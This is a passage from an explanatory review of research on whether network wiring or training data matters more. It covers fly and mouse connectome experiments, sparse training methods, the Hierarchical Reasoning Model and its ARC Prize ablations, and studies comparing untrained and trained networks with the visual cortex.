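On circles and stars, the fly's wiring was right 64 per cent of the time and the free network 70 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The pruned network had the same total length of wire as the fly's and also did better. The fly's wiring did better only than networks that matched both its total length of wire and its mix of short and long connections. The study's summary describes the fly's wiring as more accurate for the same length of wire, which is true for only some of the networks.

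The likely reason is that long connections spread a signal faster. In the free and pruned networks, nearly all neurons were active by the second step, so more of them could contribute to an answer after three steps. The researchers made only one network of each kind, so the small lead over the last two networks could be due to chance in the shuffling.

The result supports the idea that evolution found wiring that suits a brain that must keep its connections short. An artificial network on a chip has no such constraint, and copying a fly's topology does not shorten the chip's inefficient path between memory and processor.

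Evidence from the mouse brain suggests that the positions of neurons can help learning too. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used recordings of nearly 12,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, along with a map of the same tissue. They trained 11 versions of a recurrent network on three simple decision tasks. Some versions used the neurons' real positions, and training discouraged strong connections between distant neurons. Some also started with stronger connections between neurons that had been active together in the recordings.

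The starting strengths helped most, and using the real positions instead of an artificial grid gave a smaller but reliable gain. One version with both, plus a penalty that accounted for how easily signals could pass between units, was 92, 87 and 95 per cent accurate on the three tasks. Several versions without them stayed near chance on two tasks.

But reassigning the starting strengths to different neurons, so that they no longer matched the positions, made no significant difference. Drawing new values at random from the same overall distribution did make the networks worse. A pattern in the starting strengths therefore helped, regardless of which neuron had which position in it. Shakiba and colleagues found the same when they allowed only positive strengths. Networks with random starting strengths fell to near-chance accuracy, while those that began from recorded activity stayed highly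 accurate. As in Dhiman's experiment, the starting point mattered more than the wiring.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers trained. Cho and colleagues trained 25.6 million connection strengths until the network could do the task, Dhiman trained 734 shared numbers for a few steps, and Jin and colleagues did not train the connection strengths. All of these results could be correct for the networks tested.

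Some of the real wiring's apparent advantage also comes from how researchers set the quantities that a connectome does not contain. They often adjust these until the real wiring works, then give the shuffled copies the same settings. Liu shows that this produces an advantage even when none exists. Suppose two wirings, X and Y, are equally good, and each works at two of four possible settings.

| Setting | Score of X | Score of Y |
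|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 90 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

A researcher who keeps only the settings at which X works will keep the first two. X then averages 90 and Y averages 70, a gap of 20 points even though the two wirings are equally good.

Liu measured this effect by labelling one shuffled copy "real", choosing the settings that suited it and comparing it with other shuffled copies. The labelled copy did better on average for all six kinds of shuffle. In a model of the fly's compass, the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, this false advantage was 0.18 for one kind of shuffle, compared with an apparent advantage of 0.42 for the real wiring over the same kind. More than two-fifths of the apparent advantage could therefore come from the method.

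Tuning each wiring separately removes this bias, but it may choose settings that no living fly has. Liu therefore also compared the wirings using only settings that agree with measurements from flies. A model of how flies learn to link smells with reward or punishment was 0.09 more accurate with the real output connections than with shuffled ones, whether both used settings chosen for the real wiring or each had its own. When Liu allowed only realistic settings, the model was 0.09 less accurate with the real connections.

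The result depended on the share of active cells that belong to a particular type. Imaging studies have found this share to be about 44 per cent, and near that value the model with the real wiring learned the task at only 1 of 120 settings. Because flies do learn smells, Liu concludes that the problem is something missing from the model rather than the fly's wiring.

Other advantages of real wiring held up in every test. The compass model with real wiring could remember a direction in the dark at 42 per cent of the settings Liu tried, while fully shuffled versions could not at any of 400 settings. Wiring clearly matters for a function it evolved to perform, at least in a model with only a few adjustable quantities.

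Training can sometimes compensate for the wrong wiring. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, describe an earlier experiment that trained networks with the compass wiring to remember a direction. The real wiring had a typical error of 1.7 degrees and beat 24 of 30 shuffled copies that kept each neuron's number of connections, too few to establish an advantage. But training cannot always compensate, since Cho and colleagues trained every connection strength in their shuffled copies and these still did worse.

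Yad and Nabila also raise doubts about relying on one map of one fly. When they changed all the connection strengths in their trained networks by 1 per cent, the typical error rose from under 1 degree to between 10 and 28 degrees. Networks trained on one fly's map failed on other flies' maps, and even on another map of the same fly made with different software for detecting synapses. The difference between those two maps was about 80 per cent as large as the smallest difference between two flies. Cho and colleagues used a single map, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage they found would appear with another fly or another map of the same fly.

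Shuffling a network can change which connection has which strength, as well as which parts are connected. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) examined this using maps of the links between regions of the human brain. The maps served as fixed networks, and only the part that reads out the answer was trained. In 200 adults, the change in strengths accounted for 28 to 75 per cent of the real wiring's advantage, depending on the type of shuffle. A small advantage from the wiring itself remained.

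The advantage was much larger in 524 newborns, but a computer-generated "small-world" network did as well or better. Such a network starts as a ring of units, each connected to its neighbours, and then random shortcuts replace a few of the connections. Bertamini and colleagues matched it to the newborns' networks in size, number of connections and connection strengths. The useful feature of brain wiring may therefore be something general, such as a mixture of local groups and shortcuts. The study's networks have only 83 to 90 units, one for each brain region, so the finding may not apply to a fly's individual neurons.

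### Transformers and the amount of data

Beating a shuffled copy shows that the arrangement of the connections matters, but not that the network would beat a good artificial one, because no engineer would choose a shuffled copy for the task. None of these studies trained a transformer for comparison. Jin and colleagues came closest when they compared FlyGM with five standard networks for connected data, including one that uses attention. On the walking task, the one with attention earned an average reward of 133, compared with FlyGM's 334. But memory limits on the graphics processor kept the attention network to two layers and 8 numbers per neuron, while FlyGM had four layers and 32 numbers.

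The tasks are also tiny by the standards of current AI. Cho and colleagues trained their language network on 4 million tokens, about 8 million times fewer than the larger DeepSeek model used, and it has about 60,000 times fewer parameters. It learned to choose between descriptions of two events, in sentences that a program had generated from 100 words. The experiment does not show whether a fly's wiring would still help a network learn ordinary language.

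Testing whether wiring matters more than training data requires an experiment that varies both, and none of these comparisons between a fly's wiring and a shuffled copy varied the amount of data. Cho and colleagues always used 3,584 sums and 4 million tokens. Dhiman used the same 12 clips throughout, and Correig-Fraga and colleagues used 5,000 training pictures of each kind. Liu retrained flyvis for different numbers of steps, but on the same data.

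Studies of sparse and spatially arranged networks come closer to testing whether a suitable wiring can replace some training data. Fruengel and Oberlaender's sparse networks lost their advantage once they had plenty of data and training. Shakiba and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse networks with spatial constraints learned from less data than fully connected ones. Both findings fit the idea that wiring can replace some data, but the networks did not have an animal's topology.

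Cho and colleagues' tasks would suit such an experiment. The addition task has only 5,151 sums, so researchers would have to reduce the training set, for example to 900 and 1,800 sums, or allow larger totals. They could then measure how many extra sums a shuffled copy needs to match the fly's wiring. The language task allows larger training sets because its program can generate many more sentences. If a shuffled copy caught up after ten times as many sentences, the fly's wiring would reduce the data needed about tenfold. If it never caught up, more data could not make up for the shuffled wiring.

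## Changing the wiring of engineered networks

Engineers can choose how many connections a network has and where they go, and they can change both during training. In principle, a network needs only two inputs per unit to compute any logical function, because any such function can be built from NAND gates, small circuits with two inputs that output 0 only when both inputs are 1. A network that learns from examples may need more. Abu-Mostafa (1987) proved in *Connectivity Versus Entropy* that if the learning rule is local, meaning each connection changes using only information available at that connection, then the number of synapses per neuron must be at least as large as the problem's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A problem with 10 bits of entropy is as uncertain as a choice among 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so it needs at least 10 synapses per neuron.

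Learning a task can take more connections than computing it. Suppose a network has to report whether an odd number of three switches are on. Two-input gates can do this if some check whether the first two switches differ and others compare the result with the third. But a unit connected to only the first two switches learns nothing from examples, because the answer is "odd" half the time whatever their positions. A unit connected to all three can learn the answer for each of the eight combinations.

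The theorem fits the brain well, since synapses seem to change mostly in response to local activity and a typical neuron has thousands of them. The bound applies to connections per unit, not density, so the brain can meet it with only a tiny share of the possible connections. The theorem does not limit most engineered networks, because their usual training method, backpropagation, is not a local rule, since it sends error signals back from the output through every layer.

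### Removing and growing connections

Pruning starts with a fully connected network and removes connections. Sparse training starts with few connections, so it could save computation during training as well as afterwards. In its most common form, dynamic sparse training, the topology changes as the network learns:

1. Choose a density, such as 30 per cent, and a starting graph. A layer that links 1,000 units to 1,000 others then has 300,000 of the million possible connections.
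2. Train the strengths of those connections for a while, for example 100 steps.
3. Remove the weakest 10 per cent, or 30,000 connections.
4. Add 30,000 connections in other places, so the density stays the same.
5. Go back to step 2 and continue until training ends.

Removing weak connections is reasonable because a strength close to zero barely affects the output. Adding connections is harder, since nobody knows how useful a connection will be before it exists. SET, a method from 2018, adds them at random. RigL, a later method, makes a better-informed choice by calculating how much each missing connection would change the error, but doing this for all of them uses up part of the computation saved by having fewer connections.

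### A rule based on the network's shape

Carlo Vittorio Cannistraci's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing chooses where to add connections to a network using only the pattern of existing ones. The approach draws on Donald Hebb's 1949 theory of learning, often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". Most researchers apply the theory to the strengths of existing synapses, but Cannistraci's group also applies it to where new ones should form. Units in a tightly knit group tend to be active together, so a missing connection inside such a group is a good candidate to add.

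In a layered network, unit u in one layer can only connect to units in the next, such as v. If u and v are not connected, the shortest other route between them has three links: from u to a unit in v's layer, back to a unit in u's layer, and on to v. The units along such routes are go-betweens, and together they form the local group. The rule scores a missing connection by adding up one fraction for each go-between:

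score = sum of (1 + links inside the group) ÷ (1 + links outside the group)

Suppose only one route joins u to v, through units a and b. Inside the group, a and b are linked only to each other. If neither has links outside the group, each contributes (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 0) = 2, and the missing connection between u and v scores 2 + 2 = 4. If each has three outside links, each contributes (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.5, and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The score is higher in the first case because the group is more isolated.

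*Epitopological Learning and Cannistraci-Hebb Network Shape Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trained image-recognition networks with an early version of the rule. With only 1 per cent of the possible connections, several of them beat their fully connected counterparts. But the early version was slow on large or dense networks and tended to add back the connections it had just removed. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues, 2025) sped up the rule and replaced its strict ranking with random selection weighted by score, so high-scoring connections are likely but not certain to appear.

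One of their tests used simple layered networks to sort small photographs into ten kinds. The fully connected network was right 62.9 per cent of the time, while a network with 1 per cent of the connections, grown by the new rule, reached 70.0 per cent. Random growth at the same density scored 62.7 per cent, so almost all the connections were unnecessary on this task even without the new rule. The early version of the rule scored only 59.1 per cent, so the gain depended on later changes, such as the lottery, as well as on the original idea. Standard image networks do far better on photographs than simple layered ones.

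### Language models with fewer connections

Researchers often measure a language model's error as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes on web text, with either all the connections or 30 per cent of them.

| Size when fully connected | All connections | 30%, random growth | 30%, Cannistraci's rule |
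|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 26.56 | 31.77 | 28.12 |
| 130 million parameters | 19.27 | 20.82 | 20.10 |
| 1 billion parameters | 14.62 | 16.37 | 14.53 |

The rule beat random growth at every size, although part of its lead may come from a different starting graph and a different way of removing connections. It was about 6 and 4 per cent worse than the fully connected network at the two smaller sizes and 0.6 per cent better at the largest. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with larger models, so the 0.6 per cent difference may be due to chance. Matching a dense model with 30 per cent of the connections is still a good result. With 5 per cent of the connections, the smallest model's perplexity rose to 36.47.

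The translation tests suggest that the benefit depends on the amount of data. Networks that finished training with 5 per cent of their connections slightly beat dense ones on two small collections of translated sentences. On WMT, a much larger collection, they scored lower for translation quality than the dense network, 23.7 against 25.2. Fruengel and Oberlaender's sparse networks also lost their advantage when data was plentiful.

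### What a chip saves

Removing connections makes a network run faster on a graphics processor only if the chip can skip the zeros they leave behind. Many NVIDIA processors can do this when the zeros follow a regular pattern called 2:4, in which at most two of every four neighbouring connection strengths are nonzero. In *Cannistraci-Hebb Training with N:M Semi-Structured Sparsity*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the growth rule to this pattern. In *Towards NVIDIA 1:4 Semi-Structured 75% Sparsity*, Lyu, Wirz and Cannistraci (2026) then measured the speed of the resulting models on one consumer graphics processor, an RTX 5080.

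With half the connections, a model with 60 million parameters ran 1.17 to 1.20 times as fast as the dense version, and one with a billion ran about 1.65 times as fast. If the processor drew the same power for both versions, the larger model would use about 40 per cent less energy per request, but the researchers measured only speed here. They estimate that keeping one connection in four would make the billion-parameter model about three times as fast as the dense one, but no current NVIDIA processor supports that pattern.

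Their main results compare sparse and dense models that also used different optimisers, the procedures that use errors to adjust connection strengths. A 350-million-parameter model predicted text better with half its connections and a new optimiser (perplexity 16.97) than with all its connections and a standard optimiser (18.09), so sparsity may not explain the whole improvement. A separate test on a 130-million-parameter model tried both optimisers at each density.

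| Share of connections kept | Standard optimiser | New optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30.20 | 26.09 |
| Half | 33.85 | 28.52 |
| A quarter | 38.30 | 32.09 |

The dense network always does better than the half-sparse one when both use the same optimiser. The half-sparse network does better only when the dense one uses the older optimiser, so the gain came from the optimiser and not from the wiring.

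Sparse training did not save energy either. Training the 350-million-parameter model used 0.089 joules per token with all connections and the standard optimiser, and 0.116 joules, about 30 per cent more, with half the connections and the new optimiser. The new optimiser accounted for nearly all of the difference in time, and sparsity hardly changed the time for the rest of each training step.

At 50 per cent density, network science may also be unnecessary. *CAST* (2025) describes a different way to convert a 7-billion-parameter model, LLaMA2-7B, to the 2:4 pattern. After further training on 2 per cent as many tokens as the original pretraining used, perplexity rose by only 0.09. The growth rule may be more useful on chips designed for spikes, where a missing connection saves work directly. *Cannistraci-Hebb Training on Ultra-Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* reports networks that lost up to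 97.75 per cent of their connections and were 0.16 per cent more accurate than fully connected ones.

### Random and brain-like graphs

Sparse training also needs a starting graph, and researchers have tried to copy the brain here too. A neuron in the visual system responds to one small region of what the eye sees. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues imitate this with a graph in which each unit connects mainly to nearby positions in the previous layer. A setting called r controls the randomness, from 0, where each unit connects only to its nearest neighbours, to 1, where the graph is completely random. They report that this starting graph works better than earlier ones from network science, such as small-world graphs and scale-free graphs, in which a few hubs have very many connections.

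Earlier experiments compared such graphs but kept them fixed during training, and their results conflicted. *Beyond Multilayer Perceptrons* (Boccato, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) traces this work back to 2005. Several studies found that small-world networks did best, but another, which used networks of at most 26 units, found that the best network differed from task to task and was sometimes an ordinary layered one.

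Boccato and colleagues then ran a more careful comparison. They gave every network 128 units and 732 connections and tuned the training settings separately for each kind of graph, which avoids the bias that Liu found in studies of fly wiring. The networks had to sort points on a rolled-up or S-shaped surface into three classes, and the researchers made the task harder by cutting the surface into more strips.

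As the number of strips grew, the layered networks lost accuracy faster than the random, small-world and scale-free ones. But the more complex graphs took longer to compute and were less robust to the loss of units. Random graphs shared the accuracy advantage, so it did not depend on resembling a brain. Depth may explain part of it, because the layered networks had a single hidden layer, which every signal crossed in two steps, while the other graphs allow longer routes. Boccato and colleagues found no single property of the graphs that accounted for the differences.

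### Mixture-of-experts models

Large commercial models mostly use a different kind of sparsity. Lyu, Wirz and Cannistraci note that attention has shifted towards storing numbers in fewer bits and towards mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of units, called experts. A small network called a router scores every expert for the current token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs in proportion to the scores.

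The larger DeepSeek model, from 2026, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and using all of them would take about 33 times as much arithmetic. Unlike a sparsely trained network, which is missing the same connections for every token, a mixture-of-experts model like this one keeps all its connections and uses different ones for different tokens. This design resembles the brain's low activity more than its low density, because the units inside each expert usually connect as densely as in an ordinary network.

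The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the server has to keep every expert loaded. It also makes batching less effective. If 100 tokens arrive together and each expert handles 3 per cent of them, one fetch of an expert's parameters serves about three tokens instead of 100. A busy service can compensate with larger batches, but a private computer with one user cannot.

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest example of engineers changing a network's connections at the largest scale. Their success doesn't show that wiring matters more than data, because the larger DeepSeek model also learned from 33 trillion tokens. A fair test of the routing would train a dense model with 49 billion parameters on the same text.

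### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that copying the brain's organisation could replace both size and data. Their network, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters and borrows three ideas from the brain: regions form a hierarchy, higher regions work more slowly, and signals travel back as well as forward.

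The network has a fast module and a slow one, both built from transformer layers. In the setting ARC Prize later tested, it works through a puzzle like this:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
2. The slow module updates once, using the result from the fast module.
3. Both steps repeat, and the network produces a complete answer.
4. The network decides whether to stop or to begin another round from its current state. It can run up to 16 rounds.

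Each time the slow module changes, the fast module gets a new starting point, which keeps it from settling on an answer too early. The network produces no intermediate text, unlike a language model that reasons in words.

Wang and colleagues trained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on about 1,000 examples per task, with no pretraining. It scored 40.3 per cent on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5. Wang and colleagues also claim nearly perfect accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 1,000 examples, but they report that accuracy for a version of the test with 3.8 million training puzzles. A transformer of the same size reached only 16.9 per cent on that version, so the design clearly helped with Sudoku.

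To compare the network with a brain, Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each module's activity used. Their measure, the participation ratio, equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 4 if it spreads evenly over four. It was almost equal in the two modules before training, but afterward it was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. This difference of about 3 times is close to the 2.25 times that researchers have measured between higher and lower areas of mouse cortex. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. Many networks might show a ratio between 2 and 3 without working as a cortex does.

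### What produced the score

ARC Prize checked these results in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize calls impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then ran an ablation, changing one part of the system at a time to find out what each contributes.

| Change to the system | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 |
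|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | about 5 points lower |
| Two rounds instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight rounds instead of one | score doubles |
| No training on puzzles from outside the test set | falls from 41% to 31% |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | within 4% of the best score |

The split into fast and slow modules, the part most directly modelled on the brain, added little. Even the 5-point gap may be partly due to the two-module network doing more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters. The repeated rounds, a simple kind of feedback, mattered far more, so the architecture did affect the score. But engineers had already used a similar loop in the Universal Transformer. The rounds helped mainly during training. A network trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher than one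 trained without them, even when both answered after a single round.

The figure of 1,000 examples also understates the network's training data. It trained on about 960 puzzles, with up to 1,000 altered copies of each made by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids. Every copy had a label with its own list of trainable numbers. When the network answers, it receives the test grid and the label but not the worked examples, so it has to use the label to recall a rule learned in training. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle it did not train on. There could be up to 960,000 labels, and the count of 27 million parameters excludes their trainable numbers.

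Later studies mostly agree with ARC Prize. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines an even smaller successor. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle raised the model's score by 10.75 points, and the model needed the correct puzzle label to work. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two ablation studies as evidence that the two separate modules are not the main reason for the original model's performance. Even so, the general approach has spread, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a growing family of networks that refine an internal state over many rounds.

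### A plain transformer for 67 cents

In 2026 a developer showed that the repeated rounds are not necessary either. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an eight-layer transformer that answers without them, trained from scratch in about an hour and a half on one RTX 5090 graphics processor. It solved 7 per cent of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-2 and 44 per cent of the public ones on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-1 score is slightly higher than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's, but the comparison is not exact because the developer used a somewhat different mix of training puzzles.

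Much of the model's score depends on how it represents the puzzles. A version that received each cell's position in a single long line instead of in a grid scored only 24 per cent. Removing the puzzle labels had the same effect. The grid positions gave the network an inductive bias towards spatial patterns, which added about 20 points when training data was scarce. They did not change the topology, because a transformer's attention already connects every cell to every other. The result supports the broader idea that built-in structure can replace data, though this structure came from an engineer's knowledge of grids and not from the brain.

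The run also used little energy. An RTX 5090 draws at most 575 watts, so the 90-minute run used up to 3.1 megajoules, or about 7.8 kilojoules for each of the 400 puzzles and 18 for each one solved. A brain uses about 6 kilojoules on one of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but that excludes the energy it used while the person was growing up, whereas the model's figure includes all its training. However, the model learned only to solve these puzzles, and large language models now do far better on them.

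### A fixed network and a growing dataset

Sparse training treats learning partly as a change in wiring. A 2026 study from Bar-Ilan University instead supports the view that learning mostly changes the strengths of existing connections. Yanir Harel, Ido Kanter and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, using BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. They trained it on different amounts of Wikipedia text and tested how many connections they could remove without lowering its accuracy. Neuroscience News' *Learning Depends on Refining Existing Neural Connections* reports that more data improved the network, but the share of removable connections stayed roughly the same.

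The article concludes that learning relies on adjusting connection strengths, not on reorganising the network. The experiment is weak evidence for that because the researchers fixed the architecture in advance, so they could not test whether new wiring would have helped. The connections that survived could also have differed between datasets, in which case the useful part of the wiring did change. The experiment does show that the network had many more connections than it needed, however much data it learned from. The training sets were tiny subsets of Wikipedia, so the result may not hold for large models.

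Harel also says there is no evidence that brains can continuously reorganise their wiring on a large scale. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues, by contrast, base sparse training on the way synapses constantly form and disappear. Both can be right if individual synapses come and go while the overall pattern of connections between regions and cell types stays the same.

In simpler simulations, networks with more output units could lose a smaller share of their connections, according to the study's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints. That share did not depend on the size of the training set. The output units represent the different answers a network has to tell apart, and a language model has one for every possible next token. Abu-Mostafa's bound also depends on the complexity of the problem and not on the number of examples.

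## Whether architecture or training makes networks resemble the visual cortex

Engineers judge a network's wiring by how well the network does its task, and neuroscientists also look at how closely its activity resembles a brain's. Most of this work concerns vision, because researchers can show the same photographs to a network and to a person or a monkey. If a network resembles the brain before any training, the resemblance has to come from its architecture, so these comparisons bear directly on whether wiring matters more than training data.

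### How researchers score the resemblance

Visual signals reach the cortex in area V1, which responds to simple features such as edges. They continue through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. In monkeys, researchers record from these areas with electrodes. In people, they mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing many neurons.

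The usual method has four steps:

1. Show a large set of photographs to the network and to the brain, and record the responses of both.
2. For each voxel or neuron, find the weighted sum of the network's unit activities that comes closest to the brain's responses.
3. Use those weights to predict the responses to photographs left out of step 2.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, and average it over voxels or neurons.

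A voxel responds slightly differently each time a person sees the same photograph, so no model can predict it perfectly. Many researchers correct for this. If noise limits the correlation to 0.6 and a network reaches 0.3, they report 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

A second method, representational similarity analysis, doesn't require fitting. Researchers measure how much the network's responses differ for every pair of pictures, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. A network scores well if, for example, it responds similarly to a dog and a wolf and differently to a cup, as the brain does.

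Step 2 of the first method is a kind of learning. An "untrained" network has random connection strengths, but the weights that link it to the brain come from many recorded brain responses.

### Random networks that predict the brain

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University published tests of untrained networks in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes the experiment. The researchers built fully connected networks, vision transformers and convolutional networks, all with random connection strengths. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture, and the network uses the same connection strengths at every position.

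They then added orders of magnitude more random units to the last layer of each network and compared the networks with recordings from V4 and IT in monkeys and with fMRI from people. All three kinds improved at least a little, but the convolutional networks improved far more. In some cases they rivalled a trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, at predicting monkey IT. In people, the best of them came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70 per cent of its score in higher ones.

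Widening helps because it gives the fitting step more units to combine. A single random unit is unlikely to match a given voxel, but a weighted sum of thousands can come close if the units carry useful information about the picture. The widened transformers and fully connected networks had just as many units and still did much worse, so the number of units alone cannot explain the result.

When the researchers removed the non-linear step, which replaces a unit's negative values with zero, the scores dropped sharply and extra width no longer helped. The scores also fell when they scrambled the pixels' positions, so that each unit received scattered points instead of a patch, although the number of parameters stayed about the same. The scrambling test resembles the shuffling experiments on the fly's brain and is the best evidence here that topology matters.

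The result doesn't establish the broader claim that brains owe their abilities to wiring. Repeating one set of connection strengths across the whole image is an engineering technique, and neurons have no known way of copying their synapses from one place to another. AlexNet is also an old network to compare against. In their commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) make the more modest claim that structure alone can "help to explain" the resemblance.

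*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* goes further, reporting that networks with random, untrained connection strengths beat trained image classifiers on both scoring methods. But the researchers found these architectures with an evolutionary search that used brain data to select for resemblance to the brain, so the result is closer to an imitation of evolution than to a network built without data.

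### A lead that depended on the analysis

Untrained networks can also appear to match the visual cortex better than trained ones because of the scoring method. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared small convolutional networks before and after training on 8,000 tiny photographs. With similarity analysis, the untrained network scored 0.053 at V1 and the trained one 0.022, but the brightness of each picture alone, without any network, scored 0.054. The untrained network's lead also disappeared when the test pictures were as small as the training ones.

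Leutenegger has since added a note to the paper saying that its central result is not robust. The follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), traces the untrained network's lead to how the data were normalised. If the analysis keeps each voxel's typical response level, the comparison mostly reflects how strongly each picture drives V1 overall, which depends on the picture's contrast. In a second fMRI dataset, the untrained network led by 0.116 when those levels were kept, but trailed by 0.009 once the differences in overall strength were removed.

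With the fitted method, the trained network scored higher in both datasets, including in all eight people in the second. A simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast scored higher than every network, trained or not. These networks were small and lacked the extra width of those in the Johns Hopkins study, so the correction does not overturn that study. But the results show that a high score at V1 can come from very simple properties of a picture.

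### Varying architecture and training separately

Most comparisons use existing networks, which differ in architecture, data and training method all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves. They used several architectures and many sizes, and varied the training data from one labelled photograph per category to a full collection of more than a million. They scored each network on how closely it matched recordings from monkeys' visual areas, and separately on whether it confused the same objects as primates do.

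Architecture mattered most when data was scarce. Two families of convolutional network, ResNet and EfficientNet, scored well on resemblance to the visual cortex before any training. CORnet, a network with feedback connections modelled on the visual cortex, scored well after very little training. Vision transformers started low and needed much more data. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, also started low, so convolution alone does not guarantee a high initial score. With enough training, all of them reached similar scores.

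Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve to each kind of score, where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

| Training computation (operations) | Brain score | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The brain score levels off at 0.48, while the behaviour score keeps rising. By this formula, the behaviour score would approach a perfect 1, but reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations. That is far more than anyone has used to train a network, so nobody can check the extrapolation to a perfect match.

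Gokce and Schrimpf also estimated how best to use extra computation. With ten times as much, they recommend using about five times as many images and twice as many parameters. This favours data over model size, but size is only one part of architecture.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports a larger comparison, which scored over 600 models against eight datasets from monkeys and people, including recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. Again the architectures differed clearly with little training and converged with more. However, using more brain responses in the fitting step raised the scores most. A low score may therefore partly reflect a shortage of brain data, so scores are comparable only when researchers fit the models on the same amount.

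In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled pictures, while keeping its basic design constant. They compared the models with fMRI and magnetic recordings of people looking at photographs.

| What changed | Average fMRI score |
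|---|---|
| Largest model, before training | 0.03 |
| Largest model, after training | 0.09 |
| 21 million parameters, trained | 0.096 |
| 86 million parameters, trained | 0.101 |
| 300 million parameters, trained | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion parameters, trained | 0.107 |

The first two rows come from a separate analysis, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. Training tripled the score, while making the model about 50 times larger raised it by only 11 per cent. This comparison favours training, because the baseline for training was an untrained model, whereas the baseline for size already had 21 million parameters.

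The kind of picture mattered too. Raugel and colleagues trained three identical models on 10 million images each, using everyday photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. Training made all three resemble the brain more, but the one trained on everyday photographs scored highest, even at V1. Gokce and Schrimpf similarly found that training on handwritten digits barely raised the score.

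The study varied model size, training and images, but every model was a vision transformer, so it could not test whether a different architecture would have needed less training.

### How the findings fit together

Some studies have found that architecture hardly matters. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2021) compared 72 networks and found that even lacking convolution made very little difference to how well they predicted fMRI responses. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) reached a similar conclusion with nine architectures. Gokce and Schrimpf also cite a larger 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues as evidence that scores level off, though they criticise it for relying on ready-made networks.

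These findings are compatible with the Johns Hopkins result because they concern trained networks. Networks with different architectures differ in how closely they resemble the visual cortex when they have had little or no training, but training then closes most of the gap. The apparent importance of architecture therefore depends on whether researchers compare networks before or after training.

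The answer also depends on the brain region. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training helped least at V1 and V2 and most at IT and in behaviour. In Meta's study, the model came to resemble early visual areas quickly but needed far more training to resemble areas near the front of the brain. This pattern matches the Johns Hopkins finding in people, where random networks nearly equalled AlexNet in early areas but fell short in higher ones. The strong result in monkey IT fits the pattern less well. ScienceBlog suggests that meaning and feedback matter more in people's higher visual areas.

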